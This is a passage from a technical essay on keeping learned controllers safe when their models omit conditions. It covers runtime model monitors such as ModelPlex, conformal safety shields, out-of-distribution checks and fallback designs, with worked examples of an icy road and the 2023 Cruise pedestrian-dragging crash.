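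The car could also discard the icy model on a dry stretch and then reach ice around the next bend. Fulton and Platzer avoid one version of this problem by restoring the full list of models when a new part of the task begins, such as a crosswalk after an intersection. To do the same here, somebody would have to decide in advance that every bend starts a new part.

### Searching for what nobody has listed

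In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) study a decision maker who knows that the list of actions may be incomplete. They include a special "explore" action, which searches for new actions and sometimes reveals one. Whether the search eventually succeeds depends on how quickly the chance of discovery falls.

In their main example, one good action is missing from the list. The chance of finding it is 1/4 on the first try, 1/9 on the second, and $1/(k+1)^2$ on try number $k$. The probability of still not having found it after $t$ tries is

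$$\prod_{k=1}^{t}\left(1 - \frac{1}{(k+1)^2}\right) = \frac{t+2}{2(t+1)}$$

The probability of failure is 75% after one try, 55% after ten and 50.05% after a thousand. It never falls to 50%, so even an endless search fails at least half the time. If the chance of success on try $k$ were $1/(k+1)$ instead, the probability of failure after $t$ tries would be $1/(t+1)$, or 0.1% after a thousand, and would keep falling towards zero.

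Halpern and colleagues prove that if the chances of discovering a missing action add up to a finite number, no algorithm can guarantee nearly the best reward, even if the decision maker knows exactly how many actions are missing and how good the best one is. If the sum is infinite, an algorithm can learn to act nearly as well as possible, though it may take a very long time.

These results are about reward, but the arithmetic also applies to engineers looking for hazards. In their first meetings they will find the obvious ones, and in later meetings they may find fewer and fewer. A hundred meetings without a new hazard could mean that the list is complete, or that the engineers keep thinking along the same lines. Bringing in people with different experience would be sensible because it raises the chance of finding any missing hazards, while another meeting of the same group may hardly change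 it.

Halpern and colleagues treat unknown states as a minor problem, because the decision maker can discover them by trying known actions. That is reasonable when the aim is to learn to earn reward, but much less reassuring for safety, since a drone may discover the state "crane in 3B" by hitting the crane.

### Estimating the chance of something new

Designers can't list the conditions they haven't met, but they can sometimes estimate how often new ones will turn up. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method during their wartime codebreaking, and Good published it in 1953. Let $N$ be the number of observations and $n_1$ the number of conditions that occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation is something new is

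$$\frac{n_1}{N}$$

Suppose a company records the main unusual condition on each of 10,000 independent trips, with "none" as one of the categories, and 12 conditions appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next trip's condition is new to the record is then $12/10{,}000 = 0.12\%$. If we remove one trip at random, its condition is missing from the other 9,999 only if the trip was one of those 12. The next trip is in nearly the same position, except that its condition is compared with 10,000 trips instead of 9,999.

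At a chance of 0.12% per trip, about 12 of a fleet's next 10,000 trips should involve something absent from the record. This estimate is uncertain, because luck alone could easily have produced 8 or 16 single sightings instead of 12. It also doesn't measure how harmful a new condition would be, which might be a parade that only delays the car or something more dangerous, such as a flood.

The trips must be independent and resemble future ones, as with the $3/n$ rule. One storm can flood many roads on the same day, so the first flood may be recorded 30 times and not count as a single sighting, even though the company has experienced only one storm.

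The method also works only for conditions that somebody notices and records. If the car can't detect ice and nobody reports it, a trip on ice is recorded as "none". The estimate can then be close to zero even if the car drives over ice every week. The method could still usefully estimate the part of $q$ that comes from conditions people would recognize on sight.

### A world model for guaranteed safe AI

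*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes extending this kind of proof from single controllers to much more general AI. In this proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model.

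A shield for the drone has the same parts on a small scale, with the grid as its world model. One objection is that nobody can write such a model for an AI that talks to millions of people or designs new medicines. The model would have to include what people do with the AI's advice, and it might omit conditions that matter for safety.

Supporters can reply that the model only has to limit the effects that matter for the specification, not predict everything, and that it can use wide ranges where knowledge is poor. They can also restrict the AI to narrow outputs. A cooling agent that can only propose setpoints affects the world through a few machines that engineers understand well. This reply is convincing for a chiller plant, but it becomes less convincing as the outputs become more general, because each new kind of output gives the AI more ways to affect things outside the model.

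Another objection is that people can't define harm precisely enough. Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole system when a part is too hard to specify. No one has a mathematical definition of a pedestrian, but a rule that a car must keep a minimum distance from any object while moving doesn't need one. Many harms have no such simple substitute, though, and it is hard to think of one for misleading advice.

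Dalrymple and colleagues also accept that the world model may be wrong, and suggest checking it during operation and switching to a safer mode when observations contradict it. Seshia and colleagues similarly recommend choosing assumptions that the system can monitor as it runs. Such monitoring is probably the best available answer to omitted conditions, but it works only if the contradiction appears in time to act. The proposal looks promising for systems with narrow outputs and well-understood surroundings, but for general-purpose AI it depends on a world model that nobody has built.

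### Cheaper proofs

The effort that proofs require used to be another strong objection, but it is now much weaker. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its AI model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source software libraries, work that used to take experts years. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

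The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. The team turned these tests into mathematical statements, and Claude proved that no input of up to 64 MB could cause a crash. According to the Russian news site OpenNET (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines. A proof checker verifies every step, so nobody needs to read them.

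People still need to read the statements that Claude proved. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists their limits. The proofs cover 239 test programs, each using a library in a particular way, running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. An application that calls the same library differently, or runs on another kind of processor, may do something that the proofs don't cover. A library that never crashes can also give a wrong answer.

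Software is close to the best case for this kind of proof because engineers design processors to follow a written specification, which wind and pedestrians don't have. An AI system could soon prove that a drone's shield has no programming errors and suggest conditions that its designers forgot, but someone would still have to check on site whether there was a crane in 3B.

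## How can an agent tell that it has left the modelled conditions?

Someone can look for a crane before a flight, but conditions can also change while the drone is in the air. To detect this, the agent needs a model monitor, which checks at runtime whether the model allows the latest observed change. If the model doesn't allow it, the safety proof no longer applies.

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method that checks for signs that the model is wrong, which may appear while the system is still safe. Mitsch and Platzer point out that if an agent instead monitors the safety rule itself, for example that a water tank hasn't overflowed, it is too late to do anything when the check fails.

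### Turning a proof into a runtime check

ModelPlex starts from a model and a proof that every run of the model is safe. During operation, it checks whether at least one run of the model leads from one measurement to the next. If the system started safely and every step has passed this check, the proof covers everything that has happened so far, so the system is still safe.

Trying out the model's runs between two measurements would take too long, so a theorem prover does the hard part beforehand. Take the car approaching an obstacle, which chooses a new acceleration $a$ at least every half second. The prover starts from the statement "some run of the model leads from the old gap $d$ and speed $v$ to the new gap $d^+$ and speed $v^+$". The model can repeat its cycle of choosing and moving any number of times, but checking one cycle at a time is enough, so the prover removes the repetition.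 It then solves the equations of motion and fills in the measured time $t$ and the chosen acceleration. While the car is moving forwards, this leaves

$$v^+ = v + at, \qquad d^+ = d - vt - \tfrac{1}{2}at^2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 0.5$$

along with the condition that $a$ was a safe choice at gap $d$ and speed $v$.

The prover can't settle these conditions in advance because they depend on what the sensors will measure. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which applies ModelPlex to a set of safety rules for self-driving cars, describes plugging in the measurements as finishing the proof at runtime. This last step takes only a few additions and multiplications.

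ModelPlex produces separate monitors for commands and for their effects. The controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the motor or the brakes, so a badly trained policy would set it off. For the car, this monitor does the same calculation as the safety filter and replaces any command it rejects with one that the proof allows. The model monitor checks the whole step afterwards, including the physics, so worn brakes would set it off. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) uses a model monitor to check whether the distance a robot has moved since the previous sample is consistent with the model.

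Fulton and Platzer's *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018) combines the two monitors with reinforcement learning. While the model monitor passes, the agent explores only actions that the controller monitor allows. Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent then never breaks the safety rule, even during training. When the model monitor fails, their method, justified speculative control, lets the agent try other actions too.

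### The alarm on the icy road

Half a second after the icy car starts to brake from 21 m/s, the model monitor has these numbers to compare:

| | Model | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 18.5 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Gap | 34.2 m | 33.9 m |
| Distance needed to stop | 34.2 m | 100 m |

The monitor correctly sounds an alarm, because no run of the model leads to a speed of 20 m/s. But the car is already braking as hard as it can and can no longer stop in time, so the alarm cannot prevent a collision unless the car can steer around the obstacle.

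The monitor did not raise the alarm sooner because the car's speed and position had changed just as the model predicted. In the previous half second the car had accelerated at 2 m/s², which the ice still allowed. Only braking could reveal the ice. If the car had tested its brakes for half a second with 110 m to go, its speed would have dropped from 20 to 19 m/s instead of the predicted 17.5 m/s. It would then have had about 100 m left and needed only 90 m to stop. But such tests mean braking for no visible reason, sometimes with traffic behind, so someone has to decide how often the car should do them.

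ModelPlex also offers a prediction monitor, which checks before each action whether the next state could be unsafe if the real motion differed from the model by up to a fixed amount. This gives some warning of small deviations, such as slightly worn brakes. However, the designers have to choose that amount, and Mitsch and Platzer state that no guarantee is possible if the real system can be arbitrarily far from the model.

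### Noisy sensors and slow drift

Sensors always have some error, so a monitor that required the equations to hold exactly would sound an alarm at nearly every reading. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, therefore accept a step if the model fits some pair of true values that differ from the readings by no more than the sensor's known error. If each speed reading can be off by 0.5 m/s, the measured change can differ from the predicted one by up to 1 m/s without an alarm. The icy car's difference of 1.5 m/s would still set off the alarm, but not if readings could be off by 0.8 m/s, because the monitor would then accept differences of up to 1.6 m/s.

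Checking one pair of readings at a time also misses gradual changes. Suppose a collision-avoidance model assumes that another aircraft flies at constant speed, and a sensor accurate to 1 m/s reads 50, then 51.5, then 53 m/s. Both consecutive pairs pass because their readings differ by less than 2 m/s, which sensor error could explain. But the first reading puts the true speed between 49 and 51 m/s and the third between 52 and 54 m/s, so the speed has changed. Mitsch and Platzer's improved monitor keeps a running range for the true value and narrows it with each reading. The range shrinks to 50.5–51 m/s after the second reading, and the third is too high to fit it even allowing for sensor error.

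In simulations of a water tank, a train and two aircraft, monitors with perfect sensors classified every step correctly. With random sensor errors, they rejected between 2% and 19% of the steps that fit the model, depending on the system. In the water tank, about 6% of the steps they accepted should have caused an alarm.

The proofs also assume that no sensor is faulty. If the car measures its speed by counting wheel turns and the wheels lock on the ice, the reading drops towards zero while the car keeps sliding.

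### Unfamiliar inputs and disagreeing models

If the model is a neural network, there are no equations of motion from which to derive such a formula, so engineers often look for indirect signs of trouble. They may check whether an input is out of distribution, meaning unlike the data on which the network trained. Checking each measurement against its own range would miss strange combinations, so a common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how measurements vary together:

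$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

$\mu$ is the average of the training data, and $\Sigma$ describes how much each measurement varies and how strongly each pair is correlated. Suppose a drone's motor power and airspeed usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, $D$ is about 2.1, which is not unusual. If power is two standard deviations above average and airspeed is two below, $D$ is about 8.9, and the drone may have a damaged propeller.

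Comparing inputs with the training data can flag harmless situations and miss dangerous ones. Before a car on an icy road brakes, for example, its speed and gap are ordinary, so the comparison can't reveal the ice.

Engineers can also train an ensemble, which is a group of networks that learn from the same data but start from different random values, and measure how much their predictions differ. The predictions are usually close where the networks had plenty of data and further apart where they had little. The cooling agent used the differences among its ten networks' predictions as a safety margin. However, ten networks trained only on dry roads may all predict that the car will slow from 21 to 18.5 m/s even when the road is not dry, because they all learned from the same data.

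### A slippery zone that the ensemble missed

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrates this problem with a simulated car that steers around obstacles. Cao and Bansal trained a world model on images from 1,500 drives, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The safety filter relied on the Hamilton-Jacobi value $V$, which is low when the car is close to being unable to avoid a crash. The filter learned $V$ inside the world model, so errors in the world model carried over into $V$.

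Two existing filters, UNISafe and ACoFi, did not help when the car entered the slippery zone. UNISafe treats a state as unsafe when the disagreement in an ensemble exceeds a threshold, but the disagreement hardly changed in the zone and stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. ACoFi becomes more cautious when its estimates of $V$ are inconsistent from one step to the next, but the estimates all came from the same wrong model and were consistent with each other.

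Cao and Bansal's own filter compares predictions with observations, as ModelPlex does. At each step, the world model predicts a list of numbers $\hat z_t$ that summarizes the next camera image. When the image arrives, another part of the network computes the actual summary $z_t$, and the distance between the two is the prediction error $e_t$. The filter then assumes that the next prediction could be wrong by up to some radius $q$, and uses the worst value within that radius:

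$$e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t \rVert, \qquad \bar V = \min_{\lVert z - \hat z_{t+1} \rVert \le q} V(z)$$

When the car entered the zone, the error rose sharply, the radius grew and $\bar V$ fell. The filter took over early enough to steer the car away from the obstacle because, unlike the icy car, this one moved differently as soon as it reached the slippery surface.

### Choosing how wrong the next prediction could be

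The filter sets the radius by adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021. The designer picks a target $\alpha$ for the share of steps in which the error may exceed the radius. The radius is the value that a share $1-\alpha_t$ of past errors stayed below, and the software adjusts $\alpha_t$ after every step:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{miss}_t)$$

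Here $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the error exceeded the radius and 0 if it didn't, and $\lambda$ sets the speed of adjustment. Cao and Bansal used $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$. Each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which makes the radius larger, and each step without a miss raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.01. These changes balance when 20% of steps are misses, which is the target rate. If $\alpha_t$ falls to zero, the radius becomes infinite and no miss is possible until $\alpha_t$ rises above zero again.

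This is why the method needs no assumption about where the errors come from. After $T$ steps, the share of misses differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha) + \lambda}{T\lambda} = \frac{17}{T}$$

with these settings. After 100 steps the share could still be as high as 37%, but after 1,000 steps it can't exceed 21.7%.

An infinite radius would be useless in practice because it would always include an unsafe state, so Cao and Bansal cap the radius at a value they calculate from a separate set of calibration runs. Their coverage theorem for the capped radius includes an allowance for errors beyond the cap. For their simulated robot arm, it gives a 95% probability that the share of misses in a new run is at most $0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T$, or 31.7% after 1,000 steps.

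The theorem limits how often the filter underestimates the prediction error. It doesn't limit how often the robot fails, because all the underestimates could come in the second before a collision. The theorem also requires new runs to resemble the calibration runs. A new condition such as the slippery zone can violate this requirement, and Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter's own interventions can too, if no calibration run contained such interventions. They rightly describe their method as reactive and without formal safety guarantees, so the case for it rests on the experiments.

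### A vase and a tomato

In a simulated task, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model had learned from 3,000 runs, 1,286 of them failures. Under normal conditions, the new filter had the fewest failures and succeeded about as often as the others. Cao and Bansal then made the world model less accurate by changing the length of its time steps or delaying its camera images. Under these conditions, the new filter succeeded most often and failed much less than ACoFi or a filter that didn't adapt. UNISafe had even fewer failures, but it classified so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled. The ensemble that had missed the slippery zone was too sensitive here, so it would have been hard to find one threshold that suited both tasks.

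A real robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed 20 successful and 20 failed throws with each of four filters in each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. In normal conditions, every filter prevented many of the failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, only UNISafe and the new filter still did well. When the camera images arrived ten steps late (about two thirds of a second), the best of the older filters rescued half as many throws as the new one.

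These results are encouraging because the filter worked on real hardware and coped with errors that the ensemble missed. It took about 40 milliseconds per step, more than twice as long as the others but within the 67 milliseconds available. However, the arm was repeating recorded movements until a filter intervened, so the hardware test doesn't show how well a robot would continue its task afterwards. In the simulation, the robot often failed to finish the task.

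### When a reading could mean several states

Sometimes the model is right but the agent is wrong about which state it is in, as when the drone is in 3A but registers 2A. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by having the perception network output a set of possible states. Its shield permits an action only if it is safe in every state in the set.

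Conformal prediction determines how large the set must be. The developers run the network on labelled images that it didn't train on and record the probability it gives the correct state. Suppose that probability is at least 8% for 95% of the images. The software then includes every state to which the network gives at least 8%. If the network gives 2A a probability of 70% and 3A a probability of 25% for a new image, the set contains both. The shield blocks east because it is forbidden in 3A, but allows north because it is safe in both cells. For new images of the same kind as the labelled ones, the set contains the true state about 95% of the time.

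Scarbro and colleagues tested the shield on a simulated aircraft-taxiing task, with a small wheeled robot in place of the aircraft. A network used camera images to estimate the robot's distance from the centreline as one of five values and its heading as one of three, giving 15 states. The robot could go straight, left or right, and a command had the wrong effect 10% of the time. The researchers measured the network's errors on test images, added them to the model, and used a model checker to calculate what would happen over up to 30 steps.

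Compared with a shield that used only the network's single best guess, the new shield generally made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far. But sometimes no action was safe in every state in the set, and the robot got stuck. With 95% sets this was rare, and the robot completed its run more often than with the ordinary shield. With 99% and 99.5% sets, it got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs. Part of the drop in failures at these settings came from the robot stopping. Stopping may be fine on a taxiway, where an aircraft can wait for help, but it isn't possible in the air.

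The 95% applies to each image separately. If the errors were independent, the chance that all the sets in a 30-step run contained the true state would be $0.95^{30}$, or 21%. Even the 95% may not hold in use, because the labelled images were taken with the robot placed at random, whereas a shielded robot visits some states more than others. Scarbro and colleagues leave a safety guarantee for imperfect perception to future work. No set will include a baggage cart on the taxiway, because none of the 15 states includes one.

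### Watching the operating conditions in flight

Engineers can also monitor whether a system is still inside its written operational design domain. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 flights in October 2022 in which the German Aerospace Center tested this. A six-rotor drone stood in for an air taxi looking for people on its landing site, and mannequins stood in for the people. The learned component was an image detector, not a reinforcement-learning agent, but an agent that relied on the detector's output would need the same checks.

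The detector's ODD covered heights of 20 to 50 m, speeds up to 10 m/s, camera angles within 10° of vertical and a set of permitted areas. Even these simple limits took some work to monitor. Satellite positioning gave height above a standard model of the Earth's shape, so the software had to look up the terrain height on a map and subtract it.

Some flights deliberately went outside the ODD, for example at 80 m or with the camera tilted by 45°. The researchers labelled 587 of the 6,993 images by hand and compared the detector's results:

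| | All labelled images | Images inside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Detections that were correct | 74% | 96% |
| Mannequins that the detector found | 51% | 87% |

This is good practical evidence that a detector becomes less reliable outside the ODD and that ordinary sensors can show when it has left. The size of the improvement depends on how many test flights broke the limits, and even within those limits the detector missed 13% of the mannequins. The team made the comparison after the flights, and the monitor was not connected to the autopilot.

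For the last flight, three layers of clear tape covered the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and contrast barely changed, but a measure of how many edges the image contained was at most 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 in the other images. A limit between those values would have caught every blurred image. A monitor that checked only brightness, saturation and contrast would probably have missed the tape.

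### Missed alarms and false alarms

Few faults are as easy to distinguish from normal operation as the tape was. Usually someone has to choose a threshold, and Torens and colleagues note that a stricter one improves the results that get through but leaves the system without a detector more often. This trade-off can be steep for the car's model monitor. Suppose noise in the measured change of speed has a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s and the monitor checks twice a second. After half a second of full braking, the car is 0.75 m/s faster than predicted on a wet road that allows 3.5 m/s² of deceleration, and 1.5 m/s faster than predicted on ice.

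| Difference that sets off the alarm | False alarms on a dry road | Chance of detecting the wet road in one check | Chance of detecting ice in one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m/s | 164 an hour | 69% | 99.9% |
| 0.9 m/s | 10 an hour | 31% | 98% |
| 1.2 m/s | 1 every 4 hours | 7% | 84% |

If false alarms made the car brake hard 164 times an hour, its owner would soon switch the monitor off. Waiting for a second reading before sounding the alarm would remove most false alarms, but at 20 m/s the car would travel another 10 m before that reading arrived.

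Errors in the model's probabilities take even longer to detect. If the model gives the wind a 5% chance of displacing the drone on each flight, a single displacement doesn't contradict it. Three or more displacements in ten flights would be suspicious, since that would happen only about 1% of the time if the model were right, but the agent would have this evidence only after the drone had been blown off course three times.

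Whatever its threshold, a monitor can't detect an omitted condition if every measurement still matches the model's predictions. A monitor that tracks only the drone's position would never detect the loose sheeting, and would detect the crane only when the drone hit it. A camera could detect the crane sooner, but only if someone had thought to use it to check for obstacles that weren't on the map.

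## What should an agent do outside its bounds?

An alarm from a model monitor doesn't identify what caused the mismatch or which actions are still safe. The agent has to act anyway, since doing nothing is also an action. Designers therefore have to choose a fallback in advance for situations they didn't foresee.

| Fallback | What it assumes | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The agent can stop, and standing still is safe | A walking robot freezes in mid-stride and falls |
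| Hand over to a backup controller | The backup works in the conditions that broke the model | Full braking on ice |
| Hand over to a person | The person has time to understand the situation | A collision two seconds away |
| Return to modelled states | The agent can reach those states, and they are still safe | The friction of the whole road has changed |
| Keep learning with fewer restrictions | The agent can afford mistakes | The first mistake is a crash |

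Each fallback relies on an assumption, listed in the middle column, about situations the original model does not cover. That assumption can be wrong, just as the model behind the original proof can be.

Stopping seems to require the fewest assumptions, but the safe way to stop depends on the machine. *Physical AI* describes the three ways to stop defined in the machinery standard IEC 60204-1. A machine can cut its power at once, brake under control and then cut the power, or brake under control and keep the power on. A robot arm that cuts its power may drop whatever it is holding.

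An agent can switch to a proven backup controller, as in the Simplex architecture, but the proof also relies on a model, often the same one that has just failed. For the car on ice, the backup was full braking, and the car was already braking fully when the alarm sounded.

### Lifting the restrictions

Justified speculative control, the method of Fulton and Platzer, does the opposite of most fallbacks and gives the agent more freedom after an alarm. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

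1. The model monitor checks whether the model allows the change from the previous state to the current one.
2. If it does, the algorithm offers the agent only the actions that the controller monitor accepts, which are the ones covered by the proof. If it doesn't, the algorithm offers every action.
3. The agent chooses an action, observes the result and updates what it has learned.

Let $CM(u,s)$ be true when the controller monitor accepts action $u$ in state $s$, and let $MM$ be true when the last step fits the model. The agent may then choose $u$ at step $i$ if

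$$CM(u, s_i) \;\text{ or }\; \text{not } MM(s_{i-1}, u_{i-1}, s_i)$$

The model monitor checks only the latest step, so the restrictions return as soon as one step fits the model again. The safety proof still doesn't apply, because the agent may have entered a dangerous state in the meantime. If the car on ice reaches dry road at 20 m/s with 30 m left, the model is right again, but the car needs 40 m to stop.

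The case for lifting the restrictions is that they came from a model that has turned out to be wrong. The approved actions are no longer proven safe, and the only safe action may not be among them. For example, if a lorry comes up behind the car faster than the model allows, the filter might still block acceleration even if accelerating is the only way to avoid being hit.

The obvious objection is that the agent gets the most freedom when its designers know least about what its actions will do. A model that is wrong about one thing is usually still right about many others. On ice, the car's model has the wrong braking rate, but it correctly predicts that braking slows the car and accelerating speeds it up. Allowing every action adds only coasting and accelerating, which are both worse than braking. The agent also has little or no experience with the previously forbidden actions, because it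 couldn't try them while the model fitted, so it would have to explore them during the emergency.

Fulton and Platzer's algorithm determines which actions are available and leaves the choice among them to the agent. They suggest combining it with more cautious ways of choosing after an alarm. Designers could also lift only some restrictions, for example by switching to a second model with wider bounds, as in the proofs that use several models. Where a mistake could hurt someone, that seems much better than lifting every restriction.

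### Cruise control with a disturbance

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated car that follows another car along a straight line. The state is the gap between the cars and their relative speed. The car behind can brake, accelerate or keep its relative speed, and it must never hit the car in front. It learned by Q-learning, which keeps a table of how much future reward to expect from each action in each state.

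After training, the researchers ran each policy from 12,848 starting states, leaving out those from which even full braking would end in a crash. They did this once with an accurate model and once with a disturbance that the model lacked, a 5% chance that the gap would suddenly shrink by two units. After 100,000 training steps, the results were:

| Disturbance | Learner | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Followed steadily |
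|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restricted | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| None | Ordinary | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| 5% | Restricted | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| 5% | Ordinary | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The zero in the first row follows from the theorem, so it mainly confirms that the program worked. A car that always braked would also never crash in this model. The restricted learner did its job poorly, falling too far behind the car in front from 96% of the starting states. The paper's text says that it fell behind less often than the ordinary learner, but the paper's table shows the opposite.

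The ordinary learner is also a weak comparison. It crashed from 82% of the starting states after 100,000 steps, hardly fewer than after 1,000, so it had barely learned the task. A better learning algorithm might have narrowed the gap considerably.

In a further experiment, after an alarm, the agent earned reward for getting closer to the states that the model describes. The number of starting states that led to a crash fell from 3 to 2 with the 5% disturbance, from 18 to 16 with a 25% disturbance, and from 41 to 34 with a 50% disturbance. These differences could easily be luck, since the original method's count with the 5% disturbance was 3, 7 or 5 depending only on how long the agent had trained.

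Such a small simulation can show that the algorithm runs as designed and still works after a few unexpected jumps. It can't show whether lifting restrictions after an alarm is better than keeping them, because the researchers didn't test a learner that kept them. The disturbance was also mild, since the model was accurate between jumps and braking always worked. The experiments didn't include the hard case for any fallback, in which the approved actions themselves stop working.

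### A car that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath

A fallback can also do harm that doing nothing would have avoided. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, but hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it set off again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph.

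The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed these events in an analysis that Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with a California regulator. After a collision, the car could make an emergency stop or pull over into the outermost lane, depending on what it had hit, which part of the car was hit, and how severe the impact seemed. Just before the impact, the laser sensors that tracked objects could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, classified the crash as a side impact, and chose to pull over.

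The car was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stayed, but its map showed the lane's edge in the wrong place. One of its cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected them but never identified them as part of a person. The car finally stopped because one rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a fault.

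Cruise ranked its planned responses to faults on a five-level scale, from finishing the day's work with a minor fault to stopping quickly in the lane after losing the main driving system. Such a scale depends on the car detecting what has gone wrong, but Exponent found no hardware or software fault that had contributed to the crash. The car chose between stopping and pulling over using the same perception that had just lost track of the pedestrian.

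Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers the recall of 950 driving systems and describes a software update that would have kept the car stationary. The documents don't attribute the failure to reinforcement learning, but a learned agent with a similar fallback could cause the same harm.

The car was trying to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) points out that the term means only a stable, stopped state, which isn't necessarily the one with the least risk. He argues that after a collision, a car should locate every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath it, before it moves, and that a brief wait for remote staff would have been justified. Staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over.

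A car that stays put can block an ambulance, and Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded Cruise cars may have influenced the design. Even so, waiting is the better default after a collision, because it usually delays other people by only a few minutes and doesn't require the car to work out what it has hit.

The car could wait for a person here because it had already stopped. At 20 m/s, it would have travelled 100 m in the five seconds the remote staff took to connect. Even a driver already at the wheel takes about two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, according to research that Exponent cites, and would travel 40 to 60 m in that time. A person can therefore take over safely only if another fallback keeps the system safe until then.

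An agent can also ask for help earlier. *Physical AI* describes ThriftyDAgger, which calls a person when the policies in an ensemble disagree or when a learned estimate of the chance of failing the task is high. In one study, ten people supervised simulated robots while playing a memory game, and both the robots and the people did better with ThriftyDAgger than with the next-best methods. But the estimate doesn't cover physical harm, so the robot still needs a separate safety mechanism.

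### Getting back to familiar states

Several methods try to bring a robot back to states like those in its training data. *Back to the Manifold* (2022) estimates how densely the training data covers the region around the current state, and moves the robot in the direction in which that density $\rho$ rises fastest:

$$\pi_R(s) = \eta\,\nabla_z\,\rho(z)$$

Here $z$ is a network's summary of the observation in state $s$, and $\eta$ sets the size of the movement. The method needs no further training once it has the density estimate.

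*You Only Live Once* (2022) studies agents that get a single attempt at a task, with nobody to reset them. An agent normally uses learned estimates of how good each state is, but these are unreliable for states outside its data. If the agent overestimates an unfamiliar state, it may move further from familiar states and drift indefinitely. The paper's method therefore rewards the agent more in familiar states than in unfamiliar ones. Once the agent is back in familiar states, the reward leads it towards the goal.

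The navigation robot in *InFeR* (2025) backs up through states it knows to be safe or turns away from the part of the camera image that looks unfamiliar. If this fails after a set number of tries, it stops and asks a person for help. This order is sensible for a slow ground robot because the path it has just travelled is probably still clear.

All three methods assume that familiar states are safe and that the robot can get back to them. On ice, the car's speed and gap look familiar throughout, so there is nothing to return to. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Improves the Robot?* that going back to an earlier policy can't undo a mechanical fault or a change in friction. They add that a robot that learns from physical trials must pause them if no trial is safe under the current assumptions.

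In *Safe Deployment of a Reinforcement Learning Robot Using Self Stabilization*, Sreenivas and Rao define a condition on a robot's states and actions that guarantees it will recover without help after an unforeseen push moves it out of its training space. Their design recovers in a finite number of steps, and in their tests it performed much better than a standard reinforcement-learning agent. The guarantee is useful when the surprise is a push and the robot's actions still work normally afterwards. To check the condition, however, someone has to give a complete description of the states the robot could end up in and what its actions do there, even if the training space is incomplete.

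### Learning to recover

An agent can also learn recovery as a separate skill. *Recovery RL* (2020) trains one policy to earn reward and another to avoid violations. The method learns from earlier data which states are risky, and the recovery policy takes over when the predicted risk is high. In six simulated tasks and one obstacle-avoidance task on a real robot, the method balanced safety and performance better than five earlier methods. The paper leaves formal guarantees to future work. The recovery policy also needs an accurate risk estimate to take over at the right time, and an omitted condition can make that estimate wrong too.

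Learning to recover can require many failures. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trained recovery policies for three robots, which took between 3 million and 10 million steps, and counted the falls during that training separately from those in the main task. The paper recommends testing a recovery policy from the states where it would take over, when the robot is already about to fail. In experiments with a two-legged walker, this test predicted how well recovery would work in use, but the policy's score in its own training did not. Similarly, a car's emergency controller might do well on average in practice runs and still be useless when the car is moving at 20 m/s with 34 m left.

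*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) proposes choosing a fallback based on the kind of failure and the risk. The options include retrying, returning to an earlier safe state, switching to a lower-risk mode and calling a person. A robot in a simulator might try again, while a real robot holding something fragile should pause and wait for a person's confirmation. Having more options helps only if the robot can diagnose the failure, which the Cruise car couldn't do. When the diagnosis is uncertain, the robot should choose the fallback that would do the least harm if the diagnosis is wrong.

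### From an alarm to a finished task

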